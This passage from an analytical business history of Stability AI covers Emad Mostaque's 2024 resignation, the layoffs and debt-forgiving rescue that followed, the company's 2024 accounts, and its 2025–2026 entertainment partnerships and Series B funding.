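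According to The Decoder's summary of the March 2024 account, Mostaque stepped down only after his investors had united against him. Mostaque insisted that the decision was his and pointed to his controlling shares. Legally, he was right. Coatue had demanded his resignation in October 2023, and he had stayed for another five months. If his opponents had been able to outvote him in March, he probably would not have remained the majority owner until October 2024.

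Despite Mostaque's votes, Stability still depended on lenders and investors because it was short of cash and its cloud debts were mounting, and they could refuse to fund it while he was in charge. One investor told Mathews and Garfinkle that new backers were unlikely to sign on even after he had gone. His presence did not deter everyone, since Intel and Supermicro had both invested under him in late 2023. New investors arrived in June 2024, three months after he left, but that does not prove that anyone had made his departure a condition. The only known written demand for his resignation is Coatue's, and the account of a final push in March rests on Forbes's interviews.

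Mostaque's interest in decentralised AI may well have been sincere. He told Mathews and Garfinkle that he had been thinking about leaving for a month, and described a new project to build national and scientific models and the systems to connect them. But this interest does not fully explain why he left Stability, because he owned three quarters of the shares and could have spread control of the company more widely without resigning. Instead he gave up the job and kept the shares for another seven months.

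Mostaque's less flattering explanations are more convincing. He told Mathews and Garfinkle that "there are better CEOs than me to scale a business", and after the March 2024 account appeared he admitted to mistakes in managing the team and called himself "a bit of a weird CEO that folk didn't like". People seldom invent such admissions, and these fit a former employee's recollection that he had sometimes told investors he would step down or hire a president. He most likely chose to resign, but under heavy pressure, when the company was short of money, its best-known researchers had left and he no longer much wanted the job.

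## What happened to the company after Mostaque left

When Mostaque resigned in March 2024, Stability AI still owed money for cloud computing and was losing money every month. Shan Shan Wong and Christian Laforte ran the company as interim chief executives for the next three months, and their first public measure was to cut jobs.

### The layoffs of April 2024

On the evening of Wednesday 17 April, Wong and Laforte announced layoffs in a memo to all staff. UKTN's *AI startup Stability lays off 10% of staff* (2024) puts the number at around 20 people, a tenth of the workforce. McKay reports in *Stability AI Cuts 10% of Staff Following CEO's Exit* that the two wrote of needing to "right-size" a business that had grown unsustainably.

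A source told Sifted that the cuts would remove all "non-essential" staff in Britain, and that this meant most of the UK team. That is consistent with cutting a tenth of the global workforce, or 20 people. The London company had 45 employees in 2023, so if a few had already left, 20 could have been a majority of those remaining.

The savings were small. Even if all non-compute costs in the October 2023 forecast had been wages, cutting them by a tenth would have saved less than 4 percent of total spending. The company needed relief from its cloud contracts, which only its suppliers could grant.

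### The rescue of June 2024

On 25 June 2024 the company announced new investors and a new chief executive, Prem Akkaraju, who had run the visual effects company Weta Digital. Sean Parker, a co-founder of the music-sharing service Napster and the first president of Facebook, became executive chairman. Wong and Laforte stayed in their old posts. The investors included the venture firm Greycroft, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Akkaraju and Parker (Stability AI, 2024). Coatue and Lightspeed also took part, and a Coatue partner, Colin Bryant, joined the board.

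The company did not say how much it had raised, but Reuters' *Cash-strapped Stability AI raises $80 million with new CEO and board* (2024) put the amount at about $80 million, citing a person familiar with the matter. The money may not all have arrived at once. The company called the deal an "initial round", and Sifted later referred to earlier reports that it had raised $50 million and was seeking another $30 million.

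The suppliers' concessions were worth more than the new cash. Complete Music Update's *Stability AI raises new finance, appoints Sean Parker as Chair* (2024), citing The Information, reported that cloud providers and other suppliers had agreed to forgive about $100 million in debt and release the company from $300 million in future obligations. SiliconANGLE (2024), citing the Wall Street Journal, gave nearly the same figures but put the debt at "more than" $100 million.

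Stability had promised to spend the $300 million later, enough for about three years of compute at the rate in the October 2023 forecast. If the contracts had stayed in force, $80 million would not have covered even one of those years, so the new investors had good reason to insist on Stability's release from them.

The suppliers may have agreed because the London company owed far more than its assets were worth, so they could expect to recover little if it went bankrupt, and they could rent the freed chips to other customers. Akkaraju later told Hays (2024) that he had "cut deals" based on "alignment of interests" (*Stability AI's new CEO, hired six months ago, says business growing*). This may mean that some creditors received shares or promises of future business in return, but he did not give the terms.

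Coatue had called for Mostaque's resignation in October 2023, so its return fits the view that he was the obstacle. It also had financial reasons to return, since the debts were gone and a shareholder that stays out of a rescue risks losing most of its earlier investment. Palazzolo and Mascarenhas reported for The Information that the new money could lower the company's valuation and would probably shrink some existing investors' stakes.

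Mostaque may also have had to consent to the deal, because British filings listed him as still controlling the London company in June. The register may have been out of date, however. His control ended that October, when an American company, Stability AI, Inc., took his place. This may have been a reorganisation in which shareholders swapped their London shares for shares in the American parent, so he may still own part of the business.

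### "No debt" and the accounts for 2024

Akkaraju said at a Fortune conference on 9 December 2024, "We have now a clean balance sheet, no debt, nothing." He reported "triple digit growth" but declined to disclose revenue. Asked how bad things had been, he said Apple had been 90 days from bankruptcy in 1997, "closer than this company was". That comparison understates Stability's trouble, because its cash at the end of 2023 would have covered about two weeks' spending at the rate Bloomberg reported.

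The London company's accounts for 2024 run to 31 December, three weeks after his statement. Endole summarises them as follows, with the previous year's figures.

| | 31 December 2023 | 31 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | £3.29 million | £19.05 million |
| Total assets | £12.26 million | £23.47 million |
| Total liabilities | £55.87 million | £65.18 million |
| Net liabilities | £43.61 million | £41.71 million |
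| Turnover | not reported | £43.93 million |
| Employees | 45 | 59 |

The two columns are not fully comparable because only the 2024 accounts include the London company's subsidiaries, so the rise from 45 to 59 employees does not show that the company was hiring.

Taken literally, "no debt, nothing" was wrong for the London group, which owed £65 million and had assets worth about a third of that. Endole does not break down the liabilities, so their makeup can only be inferred. They were probably not mostly old cloud bills, because the $100 million that suppliers reportedly forgave was more than the London company had owed in total six months earlier.

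Most of the liabilities may be the rescue money. At the exchange rate of the time, £65.18 million was about $82 million, close to the reported $80 million. The money may have come in through convertible notes, which the company has since confirmed using at some point after June 2024. Or investors may have put it into the American parent, which then lent it to the London company. The match is probably partly chance, since the liabilities would also include ordinary bills, taxes and perhaps customers' advance payments.

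If the debt was a loan from the parent, it would not appear in accounts for the whole business, because one part would owe money to another, and Akkaraju could fairly have said that the business had no outside debt. If it was convertible notes, the business would still owe money to outsiders. He may also have meant only that the company had no overdue bills or bank loans, which is how many listeners would have understood him. American private companies generally do not publish accounts, so the parent's position remains unknown.

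The turnover of about $56 million supports his claim of growth, as it is five times the $11 million that managers had forecast for 2023. Since the company took in less than $5 million in the first quarter of 2024, its average monthly revenue for the rest of the year must have been more than three times as high. Sacra, which researches private companies, estimated 2024 revenue at a similar $50 million. But turnover in these accounts could include fees that the London group charged its American parent for research, or a few large one-off licences, so it is not a reliable measure of regular sales to customers.

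For a year, outsiders could not check any of this. Companies House's *Company Overview for STABILITY AI LTD (12295325)* gave 30 September 2025 as the deadline for the 2024 accounts. The company filed them on 27 December 2025. Companies can apply for more time, so the date alone does not prove that Stability AI broke the rules.

### Entertainment partners and the August 2026 funding round

By the end of 2024, Stability was focusing on licences and its API, a paid service that lets customers' software use models running on Stability's systems. The film director James Cameron had joined the board. In 2025, the marketing group WPP invested an undisclosed sum and agreed to use Stability's models in its image, video and audio work.

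Universal Music Group agreed in October 2025 to develop AI music tools with Stability, and Warner Music Group announced a partnership a month later, according to The Next Web's *Stability AI raises $76mn from Universal, Warner, Sony Music and EA*. The games publisher Electronic Arts signed a deal to build models on its own catalogue. In May 2026, Stability released Stable Audio 3.0, a family of music models with downloadable weights. The company says it trained them entirely on licensed data.

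On 25 August 2026 Stability AI (2026) announced that it had raised $76 million in a Series B, usually a startup's second large round after the seed. New investors included Electronic Arts, AMD Ventures, Pacific Alliance Ventures, and Universal, Warner and Sony Music Group. Coatue, Greycroft, Kadmos Capital, Parker and Schmidt invested again, and Coatue's co-founder Thomas Laffont joined the board. The company said it had raised $232 million since Akkaraju's appointment, counting two equity rounds and convertible notes. About $156 million of that came before the Series B, nearly twice the reported size of the 2024 rescue.

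Investment from customers and partners is a good sign for a product, but profit would be stronger evidence of financial health. A record company that owns shares also gains some influence over a technology that could hurt its business. Stability AI did not disclose a valuation, so it is impossible to tell whether it has regained its 2022 valuation of $1 billion. The Next Web reports that copyright cases against Stability AI continue, and that it has closed its London office and now operates mainly from the United States.

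Akkaraju presents the company as building its tools with artists. "I find it incomprehensible creating creator tools without creators," he said at a conference in September 2026. *Stability AI CEO* (Cheng, 2026) reports that he also predicted there that Stability's tools would be essential to making all music within a year. The prediction is a sales pitch, but it shows how far the company has moved from its broad ambitions of 2022.

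### Mostaque's defence

After the March 2024 account appeared, Mostaque argued that critics were holding Stability to an unfair standard. "OpenAI had 7 years and over a billion to build, plus Microsoft," he wrote in a reply quoted by The Decoder. He said other companies in the field had spent much more for a fraction of the revenue, and that few two-year-old companies were building leading models for several kinds of media. While admitting to problems with team management and a late start on revenue, he predicted that the company would "fly" with "a good new business CEO".

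His point about money is fair, since Stability had raised far less than OpenAI even with Intel's investment. But it also needed to take on less with that money. The Next Web's *Stable Diffusion to live on* (2024) recounts that Stability built video and audio models, a chatbot and a set of multilingual language models in addition to its image generators. Mostaque presented this range as an achievement, but it was also one reason the company's costs were so high.

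He was less convincing when he called the company "two-year-old." The London company dates from November 2019, so it was more than four years old when he left. His description makes sense only if he was counting from around the launch of Stable Diffusion.

In June 2024, Stability AI counted more than 150 million downloads of Stable Diffusion, and it now reports 350 million. These figures support Mostaque's claim to have built something people wanted.

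His prediction has partly come true, since a new chief executive, Akkaraju, arrived and sales grew. But Akkaraju has also raised more than twice as much as the seed round, and he started without the company's old debts.

### Bad management or the cost of free models

The recovery doesn't prove that Mostaque had been the problem, because other things changed too. Within a few months of his departure, the company had new money and lighter cloud contracts, and by December it had a narrower business. Any of these could have improved the results, and they probably helped one another. For example, new investors might have refused to pay off old suppliers, and suppliers might not have forgiven debts without new investors.

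The three months between Mostaque's departure and the rescue are the closest there is to a test of changing the leader alone. The company still had its debts and contracts, and by May it was discussing a sale. His departure was clearly not enough to save the company, but it may still have been necessary, since three months is a short time and his successors were temporary.

Days after Mostaque resigned, Fortune (2024) linked Stability's troubles to the wider AI industry, which it said was facing a reality check after raising money easily since ChatGPT's debut in late 2022. Renting chips was expensive for every AI company, and Mostaque did not control the price. But if funding was so easy to get in 2023, something specific to Stability must explain why it failed to raise a large round that year. According to The Decoder, Forbes also reported that talks with three potential major customers,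 Samsung, Snap and Canva, had failed.

Free models could explain some of those failures, because a large company that can download a model has less reason to pay for it. But Stability still releases models with open weights, and so does Black Forest Labs, which Rombach and Blattmann helped found after leaving. Sacra's *Stability AI moves to usage-based monetization* describes both companies as also selling API use and licences. Black Forest Labs started later and without Stability's debts, which limits the comparison, and a company with paying customers may still be unprofitable. Still, the comparison suggests that open weights can be part of a business if the company has something else to sell.

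Under Mostaque, Stability had too little to sell, and cheaper chips alone would not have saved it. He had also let the company commit to hundreds of millions of dollars in future spending before it had the sales to pay for it. Training models made these mistakes far more expensive than they would have been at an ordinary software startup, but management was responsible for starting to sell late and committing to so much spending.
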